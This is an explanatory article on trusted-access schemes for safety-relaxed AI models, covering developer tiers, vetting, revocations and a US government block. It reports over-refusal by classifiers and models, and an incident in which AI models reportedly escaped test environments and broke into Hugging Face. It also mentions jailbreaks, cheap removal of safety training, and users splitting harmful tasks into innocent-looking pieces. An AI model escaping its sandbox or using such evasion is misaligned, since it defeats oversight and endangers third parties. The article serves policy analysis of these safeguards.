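# Who should decide what an AI model with relaxed safeguards may analyse

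## What it means to let an AI model analyse restricted material

Large language models such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series read text, code and images and answer questions about them. Professionals use them to get through material faster than they could alone. Some of the material they need to read is restricted, meaning that the law, a contract or a professional rule limits its possession, sharing or study because it could help someone cause harm. Examples include malware (software written to damage computers or spy on their owners), terrorist manuals, some pathogen research and illegal imagery. Commercial models often decline to help people who have good reasons to study such material.

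A model's safeguards are the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, plus the classifiers and monitoring that the developer places around it. A developer can lower or remove some of these safeguards to produce a safety-relaxed model, which answers requests its ordinary version would refuse. A permission that helps a defender can also help an attacker, because the same knowledge or tool can serve protective and harmful ends, a problem known as dual use. The authoriser is the person or body whose permission an analyst needs, and people disagree about who that should be.

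### Why an ordinary model refuses

A model usually cannot check who is asking. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, suggests imagining 1,000 different people sending the same message. Since the model cannot tell them apart, its reply works as a policy for all of them. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one sender in a million could use them to hurt others. Other tasks are acceptable even if most senders have bad intentions, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large.

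The reasoning can be written as a formula, though Anthropic does not do so. Let *p* be the share of senders who would misuse an answer, *H* the extra harm each of them could do with it, and *B* the benefit to each of the others. Answering does more good than harm only if (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*. If *p* is one in a million, *H* has to be about a million times *B* for refusing to be better. That ratio is implausible for most questions but quite possible for one about a weapon that could kill thousands. *H* counts only extra harm, so an answer that anyone can find in a textbook adds little to it. Nobody can measure *p* for a real request, so the developer has to guess it.

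When a model has to guess who is asking, some honest people are refused help. Anthropic tells Claude to withhold content that would give real help towards mass-casualty weapons, even from someone who is probably doing vaccine research. It also tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful reply as automatically safe. Vetting means checking who an applicant is, whom they work for and why they need access. It is an attempt to lower *p* by replacing the crowd of possible senders with a group in which misuse should be rarer. A scheme that gives vetted users access the public does not get is called trusted access or, in some sources, managed access.

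### What safeguards consist of

As a first safeguard, developers train a model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one for help stealing passwords. But the intent behind many requests is unclear. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a programmer planning to fix a flaw or from someone hoping to exploit it.

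So developers add automated checks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two stages for cybersecurity. A probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numerical states that arise while it processes a conversation. Whatever the probe flags goes to a classifier, a separate language model that helps decide whether to block the exchange. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then takes over the flagged request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that earlier in 2026 the company similarly sent high-risk requests for GPT-5.3-Codex to a model with weaker cyber skills. Developers also control who gets an account and review conversations afterwards.

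These checks make mistakes, some of them because they are deliberately cautious. Anthropic says its cyber safeguards on Claude Fable 5 sort requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It sets the classifiers with a "safety margin", so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. This margin leads to more false refusals, where a check blocks a legitimate request or applicant.

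Anthropic classes malware reverse engineering (taking a hostile program apart to see what it does) as benign and does not intend to block it. But the October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page warned that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on ordinary models. Part of the demand for special permission therefore comes from inaccurate classifiers, and better ones would reduce it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also states that a block is not by itself a sign of a violation.

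### Who controls a safety-relaxed model

The developer may relax a model's safeguards for an approved account. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the numbers produced by training that determine how a model responds. Fable is available to the public with extra blocks on high-risk biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available to vetted people and organisations with some of those blocks relaxed. Because the blocks are separate from the weights, the developer can relax them for one customer, monitor how that customer uses the model and restore them later, all without giving the customer a copy of the model.

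Developers also keep versions with relaxed safeguards for their own testing. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because a model that refuses test questions looks less capable than it is, and the safety test can then mislead. In biology tests, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 still occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of tasks. Some outside evaluators also test versions that haven't been trained to avoid harmful answers, on terms that the developer sets.

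Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot control its use, and a user can alter it to stop it refusing without anyone's agreement. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer cannot monitor downloaded copies, impose rate limits, revoke access or update safeguards. They cite research estimating that removing a model's safety training costs a few hundred dollars. They also acknowledge that open weights have benefits, including private use on one's own machines, which would matter to a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company. Any decision about authorisers therefore binds users of hosted models far more tightly than users of open-weight models.

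### Three analysts and their requests

A security analyst at a hospital finds an unfamiliar program on a ward computer and asks a model what the program does. The analyst learns from a good answer whether the program copies patient records, which other machines to check and how to recognise it next time. An attacker who had obtained the same program would learn what it can do and which of its traces defenders look for. This would probably help the attacker only a little, since they already have the program. Developers have classified this kind of analysis differently. OpenAI named malware analysis among the techniques that can also enable real-world harm, whereas Anthropic calls reverse engineering benign but prohibits improving, modifying or debugging malware.

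Suppose a terrorism researcher asks an AI model to analyse a manual that soldiers captured from an armed group. The researcher wants a translation, a likely date, a comparison with earlier manuals and some idea of how the group trains its recruits. The same answer would give a would-be recruit a readable translation. If the researcher also asks whether the instructions would work, the reply could correct the manual's mistakes, and the recruit could use those corrections too.

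OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. According to the blogger thezvi's summary of the 2025 version, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a model may transform hazardous information that the user supplies, but may not transform sexual content involving minors, even if the user supplies it. The first rule easily covers translating the manual, but judging whether the manual's instructions work is much harder to describe as a transformation.

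Suppose a virologist has to assess a paper on what makes a virus spread more easily, perhaps as a journal's referee or an adviser to a health ministry. The model can check the statistics, point out where the conclusions go beyond the data and help the virologist decide what disease surveillance should watch for. The same analysis would show a malicious reader which results are sound enough to build on. Anthropic forbids using its products to modify, design or test a biological agent in order to adjust its transmissibility. Assessing someone else's paper is a different activity, but a developer looking at a conversation may struggle to tell the two apart. In 2026 the company cut off several users over work that looked close to bioweapons research, without knowing whether they meant harm, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*,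 which relayed reporting by The New York Times.

All three analysts ask for analysis, which explains, classifies or assesses existing material. Production creates new material or instructions that someone could use to do harm, and people disagree about whether a developer can limit a model's outputs to analysis. The stakes also differ greatly. An error over the malware sample might disable a hospital's computers for some weeks, while an error over the virus could in the worst case kill very many people. By the arithmetic above, a level of suspicion that would be excessive for the hospital analyst could be reasonable for the virologist.

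### Five decisions inside one permission

Giving an AI model access to restricted material involves at least five decisions: which material the model may examine, which task it may perform, which user may ask, under what conditions, and who may grant or withdraw permission.

Suppose the hospital analyst has approval to study the malware sample and then asks the model to repair a fault in it so that it will run in a test laboratory. The person and the file are the same and the motive is respectable, but the task has changed from reverse engineering malware to debugging it. Or suppose the analyst leaves for another employer and keeps the login. The material and the task are unchanged, but the reason for trusting the user is gone. Whether anyone would notice either change depends on conditions such as whether the developer stores the conversations, and the power to withdraw access is of little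 use if the authoriser never learns that something went wrong.

In early 2026 OpenAI planned to move in most cases from account-level checks, which restrict a user, to request-level checks, which restrict a particular question. With request-level checks, an honest customer doesn't lose access to a whole model over one odd query. But these checks cannot settle every case, because the wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking or under what authorisation. Anthropic observes that in high-risk security work, those two facts separate a legitimate attack test from a crime.

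Trusted access schemes tend to divide access into tiers, each with its own entry conditions and permitted tasks. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, allows malware analysis in the lowest of its three tiers and prohibits extortion in all of them. The company may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. Toh and Jain distinguish how capable a system may become from who may obtain a given capability, a distinction that debates about release often miss. A government could cap capability and leave decisions about access entirely to companies, or do the reverse.

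### Information hazards and what a model adds to them

People worried about dangerous knowledge long before language models existed. The usual term, "information hazard", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes false information, and Bostrom deliberately left open whether the hazard outweighs the benefit of the knowledge.

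Three of the ways Bostrom said information can carry risk matter here. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea that a capable person could work out alone, and sometimes showing that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a particularly potent fact, even one already in print. Bostrom explained that an adversary has to search through a huge number of possible ways of doing harm, and pointing out the best ones shortens that search. He also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, since hiding an idea draws attention to its value.

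The attention hazard is a particular problem for analysis. The captured manual may already be on the internet, and the virology paper may already be in a journal. When the model reports which chapter is competent or which result is reliable, it does some of the adversary's searching, even if it discloses no secrets.

Models also change the problem by supplying expertise. Restricted documents have been protected both by secrecy and by the fact that most people lacked the expertise to use them. Anthropic reports an exercise that tests how far a model weakens the second protection. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell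 the groups apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The exercise was tiny, the last figure is the participants' own estimate, and even the generalists had doctorates. Other tests of the same model give reasons for caution about novices. The model sometimes presented guesses as figures, and users who knew how to challenge it caught such errors more often than other users did. The model helped trained people a good deal when they worked just outside their own field, but how much it would help an amateur is less clear from this evidence.

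The model can also combine scattered facts. Expert testers in the same programme called it a very reliable partner for reviewing and synthesising literature, which is what the virologist wants. But this ability weakens controls that work document by document, because an answer can draw on twenty papers that nobody thought worth restricting and still amount to something a careful editor would have held back. Anthropic notes that users may also do the reverse, splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces so that no single request reveals the purpose.

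### Who should be the authoriser

Some people think the model's developer should decide, because it built the safeguards and can see how customers use the model. Others want governments to approve users because they consider access to dangerous capabilities a matter of public security. Where possessing the material is a crime, some argue that only the law can permit its analysis, even if a company or an official has agreed to it. Supporters of independent review want the decision made by people who neither sell the model nor want to use it. Others argue that analysts should not need permission, and some of them ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects good-faith researchers from prosecution, lawsuits or the loss of their accounts.

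## The view that the model's developer should decide

A company that trains a model can measure what the model refuses and then change it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that vetted security researchers kept running into refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model OpenAI had relaxed for them. The company built a test of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or chaining several exploits (code or techniques that take advantage of software flaws). GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of them. Its successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained partly to refuse less, completed 95.0%. OpenAI wrote the test itself, and the score shows only how often a model answers, not how often it should. But the company found that approved people weren't getting the help it had approved, and it fixed most of the problem. A ministry or an ethics board would have needed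 the company's cooperation both to find the problem and to fix it.

The developer of a hosted model also sees what customers do with it. Anthropic makes data retention a condition of its Cyber Verification Program so that it can watch for misuse, whereas an outside authoriser might see only an application form and perhaps a yearly report. The developer can also act quickly. When a customer's administrator switches relaxed safeguards on or off for a software project, OpenAI expects the change to take effect within about 15 minutes. If someone steals an approved login, the developer can shut it off without waiting for a committee to meet.

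The developer also takes the blame when something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environments and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and code. Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI then hired security specialists and put its next cyber model through a simulation of the incident, to teach it to stay within the systems its user had authorised. No malicious customer was involved, but the public would probably have blamed OpenAI as readily if an approved customer had directed the attack. On this view, the company that will take the blame should be the one to grant permission. Blame can also make a company too cautious, because the press covers break-ins but not cases like a hospital analyst giving up after three refusals.

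Finally, a developer can offer limited access instead of simply granting or refusing it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a malicious user can keep steering the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a finished patch or a security alert has much less to misuse. Anthropic therefore let business customers run Mythos 5 over their own code and receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but not interact with the model directly. A government licence could require such an arrangement, but whoever runs the model would have to build it.

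### Anthropic's three tiers

Until October 2026, the Cyber Verification Program had one level of access, which covered Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic then divided the program into three tiers and added the Mythos models to all of them. Much of the work that the upper tiers permit is penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, and red teaming, in which a group imitates a real adversary. Customers can use the models through Anthropic's apps or through an API, which lets their own software call the models using a password-like code called an API key.

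| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, checking reported flaws | Authorised penetration tests and red teaming, writing exploits and other attack tools | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
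| Plans | Any paid plan | Enterprise or API | Enterprise or API |
| Approved users | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login; new API keys at least every seven days | Also phishing-resistant login, company email accounts and devices, limits on outbound network traffic, background checks | Also single sign-on, and managed devices with malware protection |
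| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic asks for much more evidence once an applicant goes beyond Defense Access. For Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. For Red Team Access, a company's own team must also prove that the company runs a serious security programme, for example with a current audit certificate or a paid bug bounty (a standing reward for outsiders who report flaws) that has run for at least 12 months. The company names the team and its leader, and confirms that someone with authority over the target approves every test in advance. It also submits professional certifications, published work or a redacted test report.

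A testing firm can qualify with one recognised credential in its own name, such as recent credit for discovering a catalogued vulnerability. Smaller firms without one can instead provide a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, a recent client reference or report, and public information about their services. Anthropic wants links it can check in a registry and says a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough.

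Applicants mostly attest to their security controls, so Anthropic relies on their statements about background checks. It enforces some other conditions itself. On the API, a group of users cannot use Red Team Access until the customer has turned API keys off. Every administrator counts towards the limits of 75 and 25, and if a customer exceeds its limit, all of its API workspaces lose access until it complies again. An outside authoriser could write the same limits into a licence, but would probably learn of a breach only at the next inspection.

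By default, Anthropic requires everyone in the programme to let it keep their data. Organisations already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models may use the programme for internal work without Anthropic keeping their data. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. The argument that the developer can see misuse is weaker for exempt customers, though a classifier can still block a request as it arrives.

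The review times are targets, and in the autumn of 2026 Red Team reviews were taking longer than two weeks because of high demand. Specialized Access takes longer still, partly because Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. Applicants for a high tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one while they wait, and rejected applicants may reapply after seven days.

No tier permits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference or any request with a stated malicious purpose. Someone with Specialized Access may therefore test the control software of a power grid but may not use the model to damage the grid. The tiers relax only cybersecurity safeguards, so the programme does not help a virologist or a terrorism researcher studying a captured manual. Anthropic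 also warns approved users that its classifiers will sometimes block cybersecurity work that their tier allows.

### What the hospital analyst could do

The analyst may be able to study the program found on the ward computer with an ordinary model. If not, the hospital would need Defense Access, a tier that mainly lets users past classifiers that block malware analysis by mistake. The hospital's account owner would submit one application for the whole organisation and, if Anthropic met its target, hear back in two days. That is a long wait while malware is on the ward computers, so a hospital would do well to apply in advance.

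Suppose the analyst finds that the program got in through a flaw in the hospital's scheduling software. Defense Access covers confirming that the flaw is real. Writing a working exploit, to show the supplier how serious the flaw is or to test a patch, requires Red Team Access. The two are hard to separate in practice, because an analyst often confirms a flaw by triggering it. Anthropic lists vulnerability "validation" under the lower tier and "exploit development" under the higher one, and a classifier has to assign each request to one of them.

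Few hospitals would find Red Team Access worth the trouble. They would need a named testing team with background checks and a record of offensive work, and seats for people whose daily job is attacking systems. Anthropic tells organisations that rely on outside testers to have the testing firm apply instead, and the firm needs separate approval before it works for clients. Running critical infrastructure doesn't by itself qualify a hospital for Specialized Access either. None of Anthropic's tiers lists repairing the captured malware so that it runs in a laboratory. Building offensive tools, which Red Team Access allows, is similar, but Anthropic's general rules against improving or debugging malware still apply in full.

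### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, a pilot based on identity and trust checks, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The company expected many developers, including makers of open-weight models, to offer similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to have them first. Approved users still could not use the model to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could express interest in a separate, invitation-only programme.

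The programme grew with nearly every new model. In April OpenAI began offering a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Yet a company that admits some defenders in April and others later is choosing who gets access first, even if it doesn't mean to favour anyone. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports, citing a source familiar with the process, that government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

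In May OpenAI opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders of critical infrastructure, as Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported. OpenAI followed in June with a partner programme, which Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) described as a way for vetted security companies to use OpenAI's models to protect their customers' systems.

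In August OpenAI reorganised its scheme into two tiers under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work, including malware analysis, and is open to individuals and organisations. Daybreak Red covers advanced vulnerability research, exploits and security testing, and by late November only organisations could apply. The hospital analyst would therefore need the lower tier for the malware sample and the higher tier for the exploit, as with Anthropic.

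On OpenAI's test of advanced requests, the ordinary version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, the same model with Daybreak Blue completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI explained that Blue removed the outer checks that screen requests, but the model's training still led it to refuse. The test consisted of tasks meant for Red, so Blue could still be useful for malware analysis, but approval for Blue gives almost no help with Red's tasks.

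The value of a tier also depends on which model it covers. OpenAI delayed its model Astra in August after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, then reported that OpenAI would release Astra broadly but keep its full power for a limited group of testers. By the end of November, Daybreak Blue relaxed the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol but not on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which required Red. GPT-6 Cyber required another approval in addition to Red. A defender with Blue access went from having relaxed safeguards on one of OpenAI's frontier models in August to having them only on older models by November, without having done anything wrong. Anthropic, by contrast, includes its newest Mythos model in all three tiers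 and varies the permitted tasks by tier.

An organisation that wants Daybreak fills in a form and then proves to Persona, an identity-checking company, that it is a real business. OpenAI then runs its own eligibility and suitability checks, according to its *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. Red customers must enforce single sign-on, and by default those who use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must connect from network addresses they have registered. Individuals must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

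OpenAI states its criteria for granting access less precisely than Anthropic does. Besides identity, risk and intended use, it considers an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. A large security vendor can point to the thousands of customers it protects, but it's hard to tell how much OpenAI would count the work of an analyst who protects one hospital.

### Access for biology

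The virologist would have to look elsewhere. OpenAI has a separate scheme, which began with the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, open to select institutions that already had service agreements with OpenAI. The program's models could give these institutions more detailed answers on dual-use questions but still blocked anything related to weapons. OpenAI admitted that its normal safeguards caused considerable friction for some researchers with beneficial projects.

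OpenAI's later scheme, Trusted Access for Biology Research, accepts applications from organisations. According to OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, approved uses may include vaccine and drug development, public-health work, computational biology, biosafety, regulatory work and supervised teaching. But a customer may do only what its approved application describes, and the work must fit the institution's mission. A virologist who advises a health ministry fits this scheme easily, but one who referees a journal paper, unpaid and in their own time, may find that no institution has authorised the work.

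The customer also has to watch its own staff. It must provide a way to report misconduct, such as an anonymous channel, and have basic controls against insiders, such as regular access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks. A named person must manage insider threats and oversee how staff use the programme. If the customer suspects unauthorised access, misuse or a breach of the terms, it must tell OpenAI within 24 hours. These duties make sense because OpenAI can read conversations but cannot see into a laboratory, so it relies on the employer to detect some misuse. A colleague may notice, for example, that someone is working on the wrong organism.

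The scheme also requires customers to indemnify OpenAI. If someone uses a customer's approved login in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer pays OpenAI's liabilities and legal costs. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them to agree to this. The clause weakens the argument from blame, because OpenAI makes the decision but its customers bear part of the cost. How much it weakens the argument depends on the harm. A university could cover a modest claim but not the cost of an epidemic, and a contract doesn't protect OpenAI from regulators or from damage to its reputation.

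OpenAI limits its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to a narrower group. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for selected US government and allied partners, and free access for trusted developers of defensive tools, who may apply from any country. Early participants include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens orders for synthetic DNA, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on faster vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use the model to screen mutant enzymes, partly to characterise emerging biological threats. Such work is clearly useful for defence but also dual-use, and a private company decides which laboratories get help with it.

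### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 partner organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, then unreleased, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. The first group included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, according to Capacity's *Anthropic takes Project Glasswing to critical infrastructure operators in 15 countries* (2026). By Anthropic's count, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* then announced about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, for a total of around 200. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before joining.

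There is a good argument for starting with a few large organisations. When Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who runs the software benefits, including people who will never have access to the model. The model's developer can also vet 50 organisations far more carefully than 5,000.

The list disadvantaged competent people who weren't on it. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to individual applicants through the Cyber Verification Program only in October, about six months after the first partners got Mythos Preview. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were on the list, also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. They run so much of the world's software that any sensible list would include them, so their inclusion doesn't prove favouritism. But an outsider can't tell whether they were chosen for that reason or because they are Anthropic's business partners.

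### The seller as gatekeeper

Both companies sell the product they restrict, and both make the final decision on who gets it. Anthropic may withdraw access for activity that breaks its policies, and it decides whether that has happened. OpenAI's biology terms go further, allowing it to take any action it considers necessary to protect its services "or its business", including suspension without a refund. OpenAI may also change the terms by posting a new version online, which customers accept by continuing to use the programme.

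There is a decent case for letting a developer suspend access immediately. A company that had to prove misuse first might wait too long, and with a dangerous pathogen a delay could do great harm. But the need for speed is not a reason for the developer alone to decide whether the suspension was right, since someone else could review it a week later without delaying anything.

Commercial interests can bias a developer both for and against applicants. Anthropic requires a paid plan for access, and OpenAI requires one of individuals, so a developer that wants revenue has a reason to approve doubtful applicants, especially large ones. OpenAI states that a purchase alone doesn't guarantee access, but it could still judge a large customer's application more leniently. A small customer brings in little revenue and could cause a scandal as easily as a large one, so refusing it may be the safest commercial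 choice.

The applicant may also be a competitor. Anthropic sells a product that scans code for flaws, and OpenAI has its own range of security tools, which shares the name Daybreak with its access scheme. A start-up with a rival scanner has to describe its work to one of these companies and then do it on that company's servers. In late October 2026 OpenAI told members that it would soon use data from Daybreak Blue sessions on personal accounts "to improve our models", even if they had opted out of sharing. Johnson reported that security researchers were angry because they feared OpenAI would train models on their work and then compete with them. Matin, by then OpenAI's safety lead, replied that members could still opt out of training and that the company would use the data only to prevent abuse.

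The clarification answers the immediate complaint, if OpenAI keeps to it, but not the underlying problem. The monitoring that keeps a developer well informed as an authoriser also shows it in detail what its customers, some of them rivals, are working on. An authoriser with nothing to sell could demand the same records without anyone suspecting it wanted them for a product.

### The August revocations

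On 19 August 2026, people with Daybreak Blue began reporting that they had lost access. One user said in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, that they had passed verification on 11 August and lost access eight days later. Another said they had access for only one day. Several said they had received no notice and found a page inviting them to start verification again.

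OpenAI replied in the thread that a technical issue had affected a limited set of users and that it had emailed them a way to verify again. Many reported that this didn't work either. Some couldn't start the process, and others failed it up to three times and were then locked out of further attempts. In another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a user who had used the tier for more than a month followed OpenAI's instructions to reapply and was found ineligible. Support staff agreed that OpenAI had caused the original loss, but said they couldn't restore the earlier approval or change the new result.

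OpenAI later explained more fully on its help page that it had "corrected a technical issue in our verification process" and removed access from the affected accounts. It added, "This was our error". This wording suggests that the process had approved people it shouldn't have, or had approved them without a proper check. If so, some of the later refusals may have been correct. OpenAI didn't say whether they were, and the people affected couldn't find out, because support staff could not explain individual decisions and the company didn't allow retries or appeals at the time.

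The complaints come from anonymous users whose qualifications nobody can check, and a single fault may have caused most of them, so they can't show how often OpenAI wrongly turns people away. But OpenAI itself confirmed that it mistakenly removed access from approved users and did not guarantee that they would get it back. A developer's ability to cut off access quickly helps it stop a thief, but here it harmed people whom OpenAI had accused of nothing. The revocations affected individual accounts, while organisations go through a separate process and can often ask an account team for help.

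Other users had struggled for longer. In the thread *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, one described several months of failed attempts and requests from support for screen recordings that would have exposed sensitive information. Another cancelled a subscription in protest, which is the only sanction customers always have. Some researchers who leave turn to open-weight models. OpenAI apologised for the lack of a useful answer in the thread and repeated that denied applicants could not appeal. By late November it was offering some applicants another attempt, but support staff still could not override a decision or describe the checks behind it. Neither company's published guidance mentions an appeal to anyone outside the company.

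An applicant rejected by one developer can apply to another. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an anonymous researcher at a large company reported that Anthropic's programme had accepted them immediately, while OpenAI kept rejecting them even though Persona had confirmed their identity. The researcher was applying to OpenAI as a private individual, for work unrelated to their employer, so the two companies may not have been judging quite the same case. A legitimate researcher whom one developer rejects and another accepts can keep working with the second developer's model, but so can a malicious applicant whom only the first developer has caught.

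## The view that governments should approve the users

A government could close the gap between developers by keeping a single list of approved users for all of them. It may also know things about applicants that a company can't find out. An identity-checking firm can confirm that a passport is genuine, but an intelligence agency may know that the passport's owner works for a foreign army's hacking unit, and may have good reasons not to tell a company. The army that captured the terrorism researcher's manual may also know which of the manual's methods attackers have used.

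A developer can close a customer's account and sue, but a government can also send the customer to prison, which might deter someone who doesn't mind losing an account. Most of the people a misused model would hurt are not the developer's customers. Patients in a hospital whose computers are disabled never agreed to OpenAI's terms, for example, but they can vote. On this view, a decision that puts the public at risk belongs to officials the public can remove.

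Voters can judge officials only if they learn whom the officials approved and why. People abroad who use American models cannot vote in American elections. In June 2026 the US government began deciding who could use particular models, which provides some evidence of how government approval works in practice.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed an order on AI and security on 2 June. Less than two weeks earlier, he had postponed a signing ceremony because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests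 of hacking ability to help decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to select those partners.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, although PBS described the scheme as vetting before public release. Officials also help choose those partners. Trump told officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, obtain these models where appropriate. He also told the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

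The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing them. It also creates no rights enforceable in court, so an organisation left off the list of partners couldn't use the order to challenge its exclusion.

### The block on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had informed the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

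On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about its researchers' report of a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it was an unlikely accuser. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both this account and Anthropic's, which is that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws that were already known.

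On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company not to give any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos or Fable without a licence, and warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone. The Glasswing partners, whom Anthropic had already vetted, lost access to Mythos the same evening that the public lost access to Fable.

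Nationality is a poor substitute for vetting. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, a Canadian who defends a power grid and a security analyst working in a US hospital on a temporary visa would have lost access to Fable, while an American criminal could have kept using it. If foreign spies are the main worry, excluding foreigners might lower *p*, the share of users who mean harm in the earlier formula, but it would also exclude a very large number of people who mean no harm.

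### The law behind the block

Lutnick relied on export controls, which govern what American companies may send abroad. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular product. It can send this "is informed" letter without the public consultation that a new rule normally requires. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Rozenshtein thought the legal basis plausible, but noted that the government had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

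Others were more doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in only certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. Lutnick also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as exporting it. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone who sends a prompt to Fable gets back text and never sees the weights, and the Commerce Department said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government could reply that a foreign company can copy much of a model's ability by training its own model on the answers. According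 to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, existing rules make that argument difficult. They do not treat showing a foreigner a program's machine-readable form as this kind of export, even though a skilled person can laboriously work back from it to the original code.

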